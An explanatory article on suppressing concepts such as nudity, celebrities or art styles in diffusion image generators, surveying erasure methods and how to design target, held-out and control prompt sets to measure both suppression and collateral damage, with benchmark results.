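# Measuring collateral damage when a concept is suppressed in an image generator: target, held-out and control prompt sets

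## How a concept is suppressed in an image generator, and why other concepts suffer

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, so the programs can draw much that nobody specifically wanted, such as nudity, the faces of real people and close imitations of working artists. Cleaning the data and retraining is expensive, and the results have been disappointing. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, on 4,703 risky prompts. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417.

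Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter an existing generator. Suppression, also called erasure or unlearning, is any alteration meant to stop the generator from drawing a chosen thing, the target concept. It can edit the weights (the numbers set during training) or steer the program while it runs. The generator is called the base model before the alteration and the edited model afterward. Ideally, only pictures of the target would change, but in practice other pictures change too. Leakage is any measurable effect on images that the suppression should have left alone.

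### From prompt to picture

Most research on suppression uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. A random seed, a number the user can fix, determines the starting noise. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the model returns the same image, so a tester can compare the base model's picture with the edited model's as a matched pair.

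Before the generator produces an image, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The encoder also incorporates context, so the embedding of "sofa" in "a cat on a sofa" includes some information about the cat.

A denoising network then runs for a series of steps, often 50, predicting the noise in the unfinished image at each step and removing some of it. Early steps settle the general layout and later ones fill in detail. A decoder then expands the compressed result into pixels.

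The prompt enters this process through cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes these layers as the link between text and image. Each layer multiplies a token's embedding by two weight matrices, one producing a "key" and the other a "value". Each region of the unfinished image supplies a "query". The layer compares the query with all the keys, and the better a token's key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to that region. For example, a region that is turning into a cat draws mainly on the value of "cat".

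One more device, guidance, strengthens the prompt's influence. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

N(blank) + α × (N(cat) − N(blank)), with α greater than 1.

### The main ways of suppressing a concept

The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, known as ESD, turns guidance against the target. It keeps a frozen copy of the base model and trains a second copy until its prediction for the prompt "cat" approaches

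N(blank) − η × (N(cat) − N(blank)),

where the frozen copy supplies both predictions and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so a request for a cat now pushes the image away from cats. The variant ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention weights. ESD-u retrains the rest of the denoising network, which helps to form the look of a car even when the word "car" is absent from the prompt.

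Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no training. It rewrites the key and value matrices so that the target's name yields the key and value of some other word: "cat" might become "animal". If W is the old matrix, W′ the new one, c the embedding of each concept to redirect, v its replacement output and p the embedding of each concept to protect, the method minimises

Σ ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖².

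The protected concepts form a retain set, which the method is built to preserve. Suppressing the target while preserving this set is a least-squares problem with an exact ("closed-form") solution, which a computer finds in under a minute.

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) begin with a similar edit but apply it to the words around the target. They had found that the base model could still draw a puppy after they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, because the other tokens had absorbed enough information. MACE removes this information from the surrounding words, then trains a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA) for each target. The LoRA weakens attention to the target's name in the parts of the image where the target would appear.

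A model that no longer draws a car on request may still draw a jeep. Adversarial training addresses this by searching for prompts that bring the target back and suppressing those too. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a small "eraser" placed after each cross-attention layer, equal to 0.37% of the denoising network's parameters. Training alternates between the eraser and an artificial prompt optimised to defeat it, while a mask-based penalty discourages the eraser from acting outside the target's region of the image. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), applies the same idea to the text encoder. Its adversarial training reduced image quality considerably, so the method adds retain prompts to recover some of it.

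Steering at generation time leaves the original weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) applies negative guidance during denoising. SAeUron attaches a separate module that splits the network's internal signals into many features, so that an operator can switch off the ones tied to the target. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that anyone who has the model's files can remove such additions. Their method, BLOCK, permanently replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image network, and it works on newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity. They note that most evaluations of the trained methods have used the older network design, so much of the evidence below concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models.

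### Why the damage spreads

The key and value matrices have no separate compartment for cats. The same matrix multiplies every token of every prompt, and a change made for one word reaches others. The arithmetic is easiest to see in TIME, a predecessor of UCE, which redirects a concept while a penalty of weight λ discourages changes to the matrix as a whole. Solve its equation for the single word "cat", with embedding c, and the output for any other word, with embedding d, moves by

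(v − Wc) × (c · d) / (‖c‖² + λ).

The fraction measures how far d points in the same direction as c. For "cat", it is close to 1 when λ is small, so the word moves nearly all the way to its replacement. A word at right angles to "cat" does not move. "Tiger" presumably lies in between, so the edit moves it part of the way. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and may do the same to teachers. UCE's retain set holds the listed concepts in place, but it can't list every concept the edit might affect.

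The other factor, v − Wc, is the distance between the target and its replacement, so a nearby replacement should do less harm. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another breed of dog, did less damage to other concepts than redirecting it to a blank prompt or to something unrelated. Redirecting it to a synonym did even less damage but barely suppressed the target.

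Collateral damage is simpler to explain for closed-form edits than for fine-tuning, which can change parts of the network that serve many subjects whatever the prompt. The damage from fine-tuning depends heavily on which weights are changed. Lu and colleagues suppressed ten object classes one at a time and used a classifier to test for the other nine. It recognised them in 98.6% of the base model's images, 97.3% of those from ESD-x and only 86.8% of those from ESD-u. Suppressing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed traces of it from images in other artists' styles.

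The damage to other concepts also depends on which denoising steps an edit changes. Portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as similar vague faces, and the identity emerges only in later steps. An edit that changes the early steps to block one man can also damage portraits of the other, which is why MACE concentrates its training on the later steps.

Bui and colleagues measured how suppressing one object affects others, using 25 objects in five families. They suppressed one object at a time, generated 500 images of each, and counted how often the correct label was among a classifier's top five predictions. The losses fell mostly within the target's own family, but suppressing A could hurt B more than suppressing B hurt A. Overlap between embeddings cannot alone explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Two objects, the bell cote (a small shelter for church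 bells) and the oboe, were generated less reliably whatever the target was, even when it was Taylor Swift or nudity. The base model had drawn those two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. Weakly learned concepts seem to be fragile even when they do not resemble the target.

Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged also damage other concepts. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) suppressed one dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and scored how well other breeds were preserved, with the base model set at 100. UCE scored 49, ESD-u 42 and the steering method SLD 57. Their own method, which shrinks the target's directions in embedding space and then adds back part of what neighbouring concepts contribute, scored 79. This was the best of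 the ten methods compared, but still about a fifth below the base model.

How thoroughly a method removes the target probably also affects how much it damages other concepts, so a method that does less damage may simply have removed less of the target. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to draw it. UCE behaves like the first kind. An optimised input brought the target back in 71% of images, and a classifier recognised unrelated concepts 75% of the time. With gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the target unlikely, the target came back in only 0.6% of images, but recognition of unrelated concepts was lower, at 52%.

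### The ten-class test of 2023

The ESD paper also set the pattern for measuring suppression and its effect on other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues took ten easily identified object classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and used ESD-u to build ten edited models, each with a different class suppressed. The base model and every edited model generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name. A standard classifier then identified the main object in each image. It recognised the prompted class in an average of 78.2% of the base model's images. For the edited models, the average was 12.6% for the suppressed class and 63.2% for the other nine. Suppressing the French horn did the most harm to the other nine classes, reducing their average recognition rate from 75.8% to 49.4%.

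Later papers copied the design. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) lists UCE, MACE and several other methods whose developers reused the protocol, and *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), which surveys past evaluations, reports that ESD, UCE and MACE were each tested on ten objects. UCE was tested on the original ten classes without a retain set, and recognition of the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8% when one was suppressed. The MACE and Receler papers switched to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another standard image collection. When MACE suppressed "cat", recognition of cats fell from 98.93% to 2.22%, while recognition of the other nine classes was 98.85%, compared with 98.60% for the base model.

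Such figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. A church, a French horn and a tench (a freshwater fish) have little in common, so the original test contains hardly any concepts close enough to the target to be at much risk. CIFAR-10 includes both cats and dogs, but the score averages dogs with aeroplanes and ships, which can hide damage to dogs when cats are suppressed. To build their map, Bui and colleagues took five of the original ten classes and added four related concepts for each. For the French horn, they added a bassoon, a trombone, an oboe and a saxophone. Most of the damage appeared among related concepts like these.

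### Prompt sets for a suppressed cat

A developer who suppresses "cat" and wants to know what else has changed needs more than one list of ten class names. The developer needs target prompts, which should make the base model draw a cat, and control prompts, whose images should stay the same after the suppression. The control prompts must vary in how similar they are to the target. The EMMA benchmark also uses "cat" as a target, with "kitten" as another name for it, "dog" as a similar concept and "bicycle" as a random one. The table divides the prompts a little more finely.

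| Prompt set | Example when "cat" is the target | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | a photo of a cat | Does the edited model still draw cats? |
| Held-out target prompts | a kitten asleep in a laundry basket | Does the suppression work on wordings that played no part in building or tuning it? |
| Neighbour controls | a photo of a tiger | Do concepts that resemble cats, or have some link to them, suffer? |
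| Unrelated-concept controls | a photo of a bicycle | Do other everyday objects suffer? |
| Unrelated-category controls | a harbour in the style of Claude Monet | Does the damage reach painting styles or famous people? |
| Mixed prompts | a cat on a red sofa beside a lamp | Do the sofa and the lamp survive when the cat goes? |

Identifying a concept's neighbours takes measurement as much as intuition, as the oboe example suggests. Control prompts can be held out just as target prompts can, which is important when the developer gives the method a retain set of concepts to preserve. If the retain set includes tigers, a good picture of a tiger shows that the method preserved tigers as intended, but it is poor evidence about lions.

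## Target prompts: making sure the concept is called for

Any measure of damage needs to be paired with a measure of suppression, which comes from target prompts. The tester runs these prompts through the edited model and counts the images in which a detector (a classifier, a question-answering model or a person) still finds the target. If the target is cats, an image without a cat may mean that the suppression worked, that the base model could not draw a cat from that prompt either, or that the prompt did not clearly call for one. The work described below aims to make the last two explanations unlikely.

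### Deciding what belongs to the target

A concept's name doesn't settle what it covers. A kitten presumably counts as a cat, but the developer's reason for suppressing cats determines whether a cartoon cat or a cat-shaped teapot does too. Where the limits are drawn also affects the damage figure. If a developer suppresses "vehicle" and the tester files "car" among the control prompts, every car that the edited model fails to draw will count as damage, even though the developer meant to suppress cars.

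Saha and colleagues built their benchmark, SEE, around this problem. They arranged 79 everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in a tree. The top level has 11 broad groups, or superclasses, such as "vehicle" and "furniture". Below them are objects such as "car", and the bottom level has descriptions such as "small red car". The descriptions combine three sizes, three colours and three materials, so each object has one prompt with its bare name, 9 with one attribute, 27 with two and 27 with three. That makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. When a developer suppresses a concept, the targets are that concept and everything beneath it in the tree, and the controls come from the rest of the tree.

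Suppressing a single object also suppressed it under most of its descriptions. The base model drew the object in about 92% of images, and the six methods that Saha and colleagues tested cut this to between 23% and 35%. The further a description was from the bare name, the more often the model still drew the object. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not a red bird.

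Suppressing a superclass had little effect on images of its members. After removing "vehicle", Saha and colleagues prompted the models for cars, buses and their variants. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, to classify each image into one of the 11 superclasses. CLIP classified 95.7% of the base model's images as "vehicle", compared with 91.6% to 95.4% of the edited models' images. In 8 of the 11 superclasses, members still appeared at least about 80% of the time with every method. The exceptions were accessories (75% to 82%), kitchen objects (59% to 66%) and indoor objects (57% to 62%).

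"Outdoor" is a less fair test than some of the others because COCO uses it as a heading for objects such as benches and fire hydrants, and we shouldn't expect removing the word to stop a model from drawing a bench. But "vehicle", "animal", "food" and "furniture" are ordinary nouns with obvious members, and for these the rate still stayed at about 88% or higher. This is probably because the methods act mainly on the word they receive, and "car" has its own embedding. A developer who wants no vehicles probably has to name cars and buses too, and the tester should include them in the target prompts whether or not the developer has named them. Even a full list may not be enough. When Saha and colleagues suppressed all 63 descriptions of a couch at once, the edited models still drew couches, though suppressing the descriptions one after another worked better.

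### Checking that the base model can draw it

Once the limits are settled, the tester asks the base model for the concept by name and checks the results. For the celebrities in EMMA, Wei and colleagues sampled 300 of the 2,300 people their face detector can identify, dropped those Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably, and picked 50 from the remainder, taking gender and ethnicity into account. For another benchmark, *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) also kept only celebrities whom the generator could draw and the detector could recognise. The detector's ability to recognise a face is as important as the generator's ability to draw it, because a face unknown to the detector would count as suppressed even if the generator had drawn it correctly.

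A concept can pass this check even if the base model often fails to draw it. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), has 33 target concepts, including ten cartoon and game characters. Given varied prompts about each character, the base model drew Buzz Lightyear recognisably in 86.9% of images and Stitch in only 40.1%. If an edited model drew each of them in 20% of images, their raw percentages would be the same, but recognisable images would have fallen by more than three quarters for Buzz Lightyear and by about half for Stitch.

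Ren and colleagues therefore measure suppression relative to the base model:

1 − (images with the target after suppression) / (images with the target before).

*TEA* (2026), which introduces a newer suppression method, also reports its results as the percentage reduction in what the detector finds. This percentage is unreliable when the base model draws the target only a few times, so the prompts still need to make the base model draw it often.

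### From the bare name to a description

The simplest target prompt is the name in a short frame, as in the ten-class test, but a bare name can be ambiguous. EMMA's objects include COCO's "mouse", which is the computer accessory, and "an image of mouse" may well produce a rodent. The target's position in the sentence also matters. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) always makes the target the grammatical and visual subject of the prompt, so that it is never a weak modifier or a background detail. This makes the test cleaner but narrower, since people also ask for pictures in which a cat just sits in the corner.

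A user who knows or suspects that "cat" no longer works will try other words, and an ordinary user may never use the obvious word at all. EMMA covers these cases with five types of prompt for each object:

- The name itself.
- Ten compounds that run a prefix into the name, such as "cutecat".
- Ten synonyms or nicknames, such as "kitten".
- Five short descriptions that avoid the name.
- Five longer descriptions that also avoid it.

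Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the synonyms and descriptions. They asked it to describe the object in one sentence without using the name or its variants, and then to add detail. For example, a dog became "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". A full test of one object uses 31 prompts with 30 images each, or 930 images in total. Celebrities and art styles have no synonym prompts because proper names rarely have synonyms.

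The compounds test whether a method depends on the name appearing as a separate word, though few people type "cutecat". The descriptions matter more because they leave out the name and so directly test whether the edited model can still draw a cat.

A description is useful only if it picks out the target, and the person or program that wrote it is a poor judge of whether it does. Wei and colleagues gave four native English speakers 94 of their descriptions, one short and one long for each of 47 concepts. For each description, the readers chose among five concepts: the right one, two that look similar and two picked at random. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Objects and company logos scored 100%. Art styles scored 80%, and unsafe content such as violence or self-harm scored 79% for short descriptions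 and 89% for long ones.

The check is worth copying, but it is lenient. Recognising the answer in a list of five is easier than naming it unprompted, and the two random options are easy to rule out. The sample also included only 10 of the 79 objects. A stricter version would have people write down what the prompt describes, and would also test whether a picture that fits the prompt must contain the target, since a loyal companion with a wagging tail could conceivably be a wolf.

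### What the wording does to the score

EMMA's erasing score is the percentage of images in which the detector does not find the target. For objects, MACE scored 98.6 on the name, 90.5 on synonyms, 76.4 on short descriptions and 70.5 on long ones. These scores should be compared with the base model's, because it also failed to produce the object in 5.7% of images when given the name and in 23.2% when given a long description. The table therefore shows how often each model drew the object, along with the relative reduction calculated from those rates.

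| Prompt type | Base model draws the object | Edited model (MACE) draws it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| Compound | 76.1% | 2.2% | 97.1% |
| Synonym | 59.1% | 9.5% | 83.9% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 23.6% | 66.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% | 61.6% |

Once the base model's failures are excluded, MACE removes a little over three fifths of the objects that long descriptions would otherwise produce. The ranking of methods also changes with the wording. MACE is well ahead of UCE when prompts use the object's name (98.6 to 82.6), but UCE is ahead when they use long descriptions (73.8 to 70.5).

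Without the base model's score, a method that does nothing can look fairly effective. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method that trains the model to treat "cat" as a more general word such as "animal", scored 40.6 on synonyms for objects, while the unedited model scored 40.9. Both scores are low largely because of the synonyms, since the base model drew the object less often from them than from any other type of prompt. ChatGPT had to find ten synonyms for things like a toaster or a fire hydrant, and the later ones probably don't fit the object well.

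Celebrities are the most extreme case. On short descriptions the base model already "erases" 96.0% of them, because it cannot draw the right person from a description. UCE's score of 99.7 is therefore almost no evidence of UCE's own effect. Human readers matched 93% of the sampled descriptions to the right celebrity, so the descriptions were specific enough for people. But Wei and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for distinctive traits, career highlights and cultural impact. A reader can identify an actor from a list of films, even though the list gives an image generator very little information about the actor's face. All 50 celebrities had passed the check on whether the base model could draw them, so passing that check does not guarantee that every prompt about a concept will work. Concept Ablation scored 90.7 on the same descriptions, so the detector found the celebrities more often after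 suppression than before. Such differences are hard to interpret when the base model produces so few recognisable faces.

Human agreement and a working prompt are thus separate requirements, and for unsafe content they conflict. Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the long descriptions "fully safe" while still conveying the concept, which makes the prompts fit to publish but less likely to produce the content they are supposed to test for. The base model scored 75.3 on the short descriptions in this group, so only about a quarter of its images showed the content the prompt implied.

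Prompts optimised by computer to bring back the target generally weaken suppression further, as *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found for methods built without adversarial training.

### Writing prompts by the thousand

Five descriptions cannot cover the settings in which people might want to see a character or a celebrity. HUB uses about 10,000 prompts for each concept, which a language model writes in two steps. Moon and colleagues first ask the model for 15 broad attributes that a picture of the target could include. For Pikachu, the yellow cartoon animal from Pokémon, these included environment, action, accessories, attire and posture. They then combine up to three attributes at random and ask for a batch of prompts that use them without repeating the same sentence pattern. One prompt based on accessories, attire and expressions describes Pikachu in a knight's armour with a sword. Fifteen attributes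 allow 575 such combinations, which would average about 17 prompts each if all were used.

HUB's prompts vary the scene far more than the name. Moon and colleagues mention synonyms as a reason for wanting more prompts, but their published examples for characters, celebrities and painters all contain the target's name. EMMA's prompts refer to the target in many ways but vary little in what it is doing. A thorough test needs both kinds of variety, which a tester could get by putting EMMA's synonyms and descriptions into HUB's scenes.

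There are too many prompts to read them all, with 10,000 for each of 33 concepts, and some will fail to call for the concept. In one case the target was Édouard Manet's painting style. The instructions asked for prompts that clearly evoke the artist's style, but the language model wrote one in which Manet sits at an outdoor café. The base model drew a bearded man in a hat at a table. HUB's automatic detector compares each test image with three of the base model's images for the same prompt. It found another bearded man in the edited model's picture and classified the style as still present. Reading a random sample of a few hundred prompts would show how common such errors are.

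Across all its categories, HUB's base model produced the target in 64.9% of images, compared with 94.3% for bare object names in EMMA. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the detector, but the lower rate is acceptable in exchange for prompts that look more like real requests.

### Prompts that rarely produce the target

For nudity, violence and other unsafe content, most researchers have relied on I2P, an older set of risky prompts written by real users, which Gandikota and colleagues used to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion. Moon and colleagues found that the base model produced unwanted content in 33.9% of images from I2P prompts, compared with 64.7% for HUB's own prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, found a similar 32.0% for I2P with a different detector. The rate for nudity alone is far lower. According to the I2P paper, as cited by Moon and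 colleagues, a nudity detector gave only 2.8% of the images a probability above one half.

About two thirds of the images from I2P are therefore harmless before any suppression, and the choice between the two prompt sets can change how well a method appears to work. On HUB's prompts, the model edited with MACE and the steering method SLD produced unwanted content at nearly the same rate, in 34.4% and 33.9% of images. On I2P the figures were 27.4% and 16.0%, which makes SLD look much better. UCE's figure on I2P was 35.6%, slightly higher than the base model's.

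I2P still gives some idea of how often ordinary risky requests produce inappropriate images, because its prompts were not written to defeat a safety measure or trigger a detector. *TEA* includes the set for this reason, alongside prompts designed to elicit the target. But I2P is a poor measure of how thoroughly a method has removed a concept, unless the tester reports how often the base model produces the concept and has enough positive images.

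### Screening the prompts one by one

The remedy is to try every prompt on the base model and discard those that do not produce the target. Ren and colleagues define a prompt's effectiveness as n/N, where n is the number of images containing the target out of N generated with different random seeds. They found that most I2P prompts score low. From a larger pool that included I2P, they selected prompts with an effectiveness of at least 4/5: 991 for harmful content and 1,539 for nudity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, use a stricter test, keeping a prompt only if the detector finds the target in all five images generated from it. They then draw 200 of the remaining prompts for each concept.

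Screening removes prompts that the base model tends to fail on, including oblique descriptions, so a strict filter can turn a varied set back into a list of names. But when Ren and colleagues scored nine methods on both the full pools and the high-effectiveness subsets, the order of the methods hardly changed. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.977 for harmful content and 0.984 for nudity. Individual figures sometimes changed substantially. For nudity, the result for SEGA, a steering method, was 38.8% on the full pool and 58.4% on the subset. A sensible compromise is to screen within each type of prompt, discarding prompts that almost never produce the concept and keeping those that produce it half the time, with more seeds to make up for the misses.

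Prompts screened on one base model may not reliably produce the concept on another. Zhang and colleagues had people look at images from two recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and kept only the prompts whose images showed the intended content. When they ran the finished set through eight generators, the success rates differed widely. Prompts for explicit pornography succeeded 97.6% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.8% with PixArt. Prompts for company logos succeeded 98.2% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3 and 52.9% with PixArt. A tester who moves to a new base model therefore has to screen the prompts again, and a comparison of methods built on different base models needs each model's success rate before suppression.

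Screening also makes the base model look more reliable than it is. A prompt that produces the target 70% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing a screen that requires the target in all five images. If the tester reuses the screening images as the "before" pictures, that prompt's baseline rate will be 100%, and some of its usual misses will later look like suppression. The tester therefore has to run the surviving prompts through the base model again with new seeds, and compare the edited model's rate with the rate from those new images.

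## Held-out prompts: separating tuning from testing

Reused prompts can also make the edited model look better than it is. A developer who tries seven strengths of a method on the same hundred cat prompts and keeps the best one already knows that the edited model does well on those prompts. Running them again as a final test gives little information about how the model will do on other people's cat prompts.

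### Building, tuning and testing

A developer suppressing a concept uses prompts for three purposes. The first is to create the suppression, using building prompts. Fine-tuning methods train on these prompts, while steering methods compare them to find which of the network's internal signals are associated with the target. The developer then uses tuning prompts to choose settings, such as how hard to steer, and test prompts to measure the finished model. Some methods need very few building prompts (ESD can work from the target's name alone), but nearly all have settings to choose.

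Building, tuning and testing a suppression method each require a separate set of prompts. The developer adapts the model to the first set, so good results there may not extend to other wordings. Tuning prompts can expose this problem, but the developer then picks the settings that score best on them, so those scores are too favourable as well. Only held-out prompts, which are used for neither building nor tuning, give a fair final figure.

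Papers on suppression use the word "validation" for both tuning and testing. Machine-learning researchers usually divide data into training, validation and test sets, and use the validation set for tuning. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) follows this convention and uses validation prompts to choose settings. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which presents a steering method for the newer generator Flux, uses 80 prompts with nine seeds each "for validation", but its final results come from these prompts. A reader therefore has to check how each paper used its validation prompts.

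### One method's prompts from start to finish

SAeUron shows how the three jobs work in practice. The module it adds to the generator is a sparse autoencoder with 20,480 features, only a few of which are active at once. Cywiński and Deja worked with 20 objects and 50 painting styles from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for suppression methods. For objects, they used prompts as follows:

1. **Training the autoencoder.** They took 80 one-sentence prompts for each object and added the name of each style to make further versions, for a total of 81,600 prompts.
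2. **Selecting features.** They ran the 80 prompts per object without the style names. For each feature, they calculated its share of all feature activity on prompts about cats, then subtracted its share on the other prompts. The features with the highest scores, about two per object on average, became the ones to suppress.
3. **Choosing the strength.** SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number. Cywiński and Deja tuned this multiplier and the selection threshold for each object on the same validation prompts. They settled on −30 for cats, −15 for dogs and −5 for bears.
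4. **Testing.** They switched to the benchmark's own template, "An image of {object} in {style} style", and averaged the results over five seeds. A classifier failed to recognise the suppressed object in 84.2% of images. It recognised the other objects in 90.1% and the styles in 76.8%.

The test prompts differ from all the earlier ones in wording and template, so the final figures don't depend on prompts that the developers had tuned on. Building and tuning were less separate, because the developers set the strength using prompts that had also helped to train the autoencoder. Those prompts named no styles, so the developers could not use them to check directly whether a given strength damaged styles. This may be one reason styles fared worse than the other objects in the test.

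Separating tuning prompts from test prompts cannot make up for a measurement that misses some of the damage. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for visual artefacts in images made with SAeUron. It found artefacts in 88.2% of images when cats were the target, compared with 2% for the base model across all concepts. The benchmark's classifiers only identify the object and the style, so a badly distorted picture without a recognisable cat counts as a success.

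### How choosing on the test prompts biases the result

Suppose a developer tries seven strengths that work equally well, each leaving a cat in 20% of images. With 100 images per strength, the measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The lowest of seven independent measurements is, on average, about 1.35 standard deviations below the true value. The winning strength will therefore seem to leave cats in about 14.6% of images, and the apparent gain of 5.4 points will vanish when the developer generates new images. The bias is smaller if every strength uses the same prompts and seeds, because a lucky draw then tends to lower all seven measurements. It also shrinks to about half a point with 10,000 images per strength.

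Generating more images from the tuning prompts does not show whether the chosen suppression strength works on other prompts. A strength that is just enough for "a photo of a cat" may be too weak for a description of a kitten.

Seven is a realistic number of strengths to try, since Cassano and colleagues report that four steering methods based on sparse autoencoders each require a search over six to nine strengths for every target. Their own method has no strength to choose. It finds the patches of the unfinished image that contain the target and replaces them with other patches from the same image. The developer must still decide how wide a margin around the target to replace, and Cassano and colleagues justify their choice with the same benchmark results that they report as the method's performance. With SAeUron's autoencoder, suppression succeeded in 49.1% of images with no margin, 85.4%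 with a margin of one patch and 88.8% with two. A margin is clearly needed, but choosing between one patch and two calls for separate tuning prompts.

Selection can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) suppressed eight celebrities one at a time. Their score is the proportional drop in how well images match target prompts, as measured by CLIP, minus the average drop for similar people and generic scenes. They ran their own method at full strength but reported each rival steering method at whichever strength scored best. Their method scored 0.296. One rival, Concept Steerers, scored 0.279 at its best strength and 0.032 at full strength. This selection favours the rivals, so it does not inflate the new method's lead. But a developer who chose the strength for Concept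 Steerers on other prompts should probably expect a score below 0.279.

Shivam and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on Elon Musk, who is also one of the eight test targets. These settings scored 0.375 on Musk, well above the average of 0.296 for all eight. Musk may be an easier target, but tuning on him would also push his score above the average. Averaging over only the other seven targets would avoid this problem.

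Researchers who have no separate tuning prompts can at least publish the results for every strength they tried, so that readers can see how much the results depend on that choice. Konovalova and colleagues report results for nudity at two strengths. A detector found 612 exposed body parts in the base model's images, 124 when nudity was suppressed at one strength, and 105 at a higher strength.

### What to hold back: seeds, wordings, templates or concepts

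The easiest way to separate tuning from testing is to keep the prompts and change the seeds. If an edited model suppresses cats with seeds 1 to 20 and again with seeds 21 to 40, the first result wasn't due to lucky starting noise, but it could still depend entirely on the prompts' wording.

Holding back individual prompts is a little more demanding, but prompts from one template can be almost identical. A developer who tunes on "a photo of a cat on a chair" and tests on "a photo of a cat on a bench" has changed very little. Paraphrases of one sentence are also too similar, so they should all go into the same set. Konovalova and colleagues took this precaution with a small classifier that checks whether the target is present in the network's signals. They trained it on pairs such as "a girl on a beach" and the same phrase with "nudity" added, and kept both members of each pair on the same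 side of the split. Otherwise, the classifier would have been tested on near copies of its training examples.

Splitting the prompts by template shows whether the suppression still works when a request is worded differently, which is the main question for someone who wants to release a single model that doesn't generate cats. The test should include types of prompt the developer did not tune on, such as descriptions that avoid the word "cat".

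Splitting by concept tests the broader claim that a method works on new targets. In a separate experiment, Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on a random half of the 50 styles and then used it to suppress styles from both halves. Suppression succeeded in 99.8% of images for the styles used in training and 51.0% for the others. Recognition of the styles that should have survived was 99.2% in the first case and 67.4% in the second. A test with new wordings alone would have missed this weakness. A developer who only wants to suppress styles used in training can rely on the higher figures, but anyone making the broader claim needs the lower ones.

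### Why control prompts need holding out too

For control prompts, the split by concept matters most, because many methods specify what to preserve. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes one such method, AdvUnlearn, whose retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object class. The class names come from standard image collections such as ImageNet or COCO, and a language model removes any that relate to the target. At each training step, AdvUnlearn takes five of these prompts and penalises changes in the image generator's predictions for them.

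The AdvUnlearn paper then measures general damage on 10,000 captions from COCO. The captions are full sentences, so their wording is new, but many of the objects in them are probably also in the retain set. The measure is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was 16.7 for the base model, 26.5 after adversarial training without a retain set and 19.9 with one. The retain set therefore reduced the damage, but part of that improvement may be specific to the kinds of objects it contains. The paper also shows good pictures of things outside the retain set, including a toilet and a cassette player, but a few examples cannot show how far the protection extends.

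Concepts close to the target are a harder test. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that focuses on concepts related to the target, in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. They ran AdvUnlearn with its default retain set and used CLIP to check for objects that look like the target, such as tigers when cats were suppressed. CLIP recognised these objects in 85.0% of the base model's images and 64.3% of the edited models' images.

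One remedy is to add such concepts to the retain set. Amara and colleagues tried this for "cat", adding tiger, panther and other similar animals one at a time. The edited model's pictures of similar animals improved but remained worse than the base model's. As the retain set grew, the model also gradually began to generate cats again. A retain set of unrelated concepts (house, elephant and boat) did not prevent the artefacts. Amara and colleagues report these results only as example pictures, without counts, which show the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

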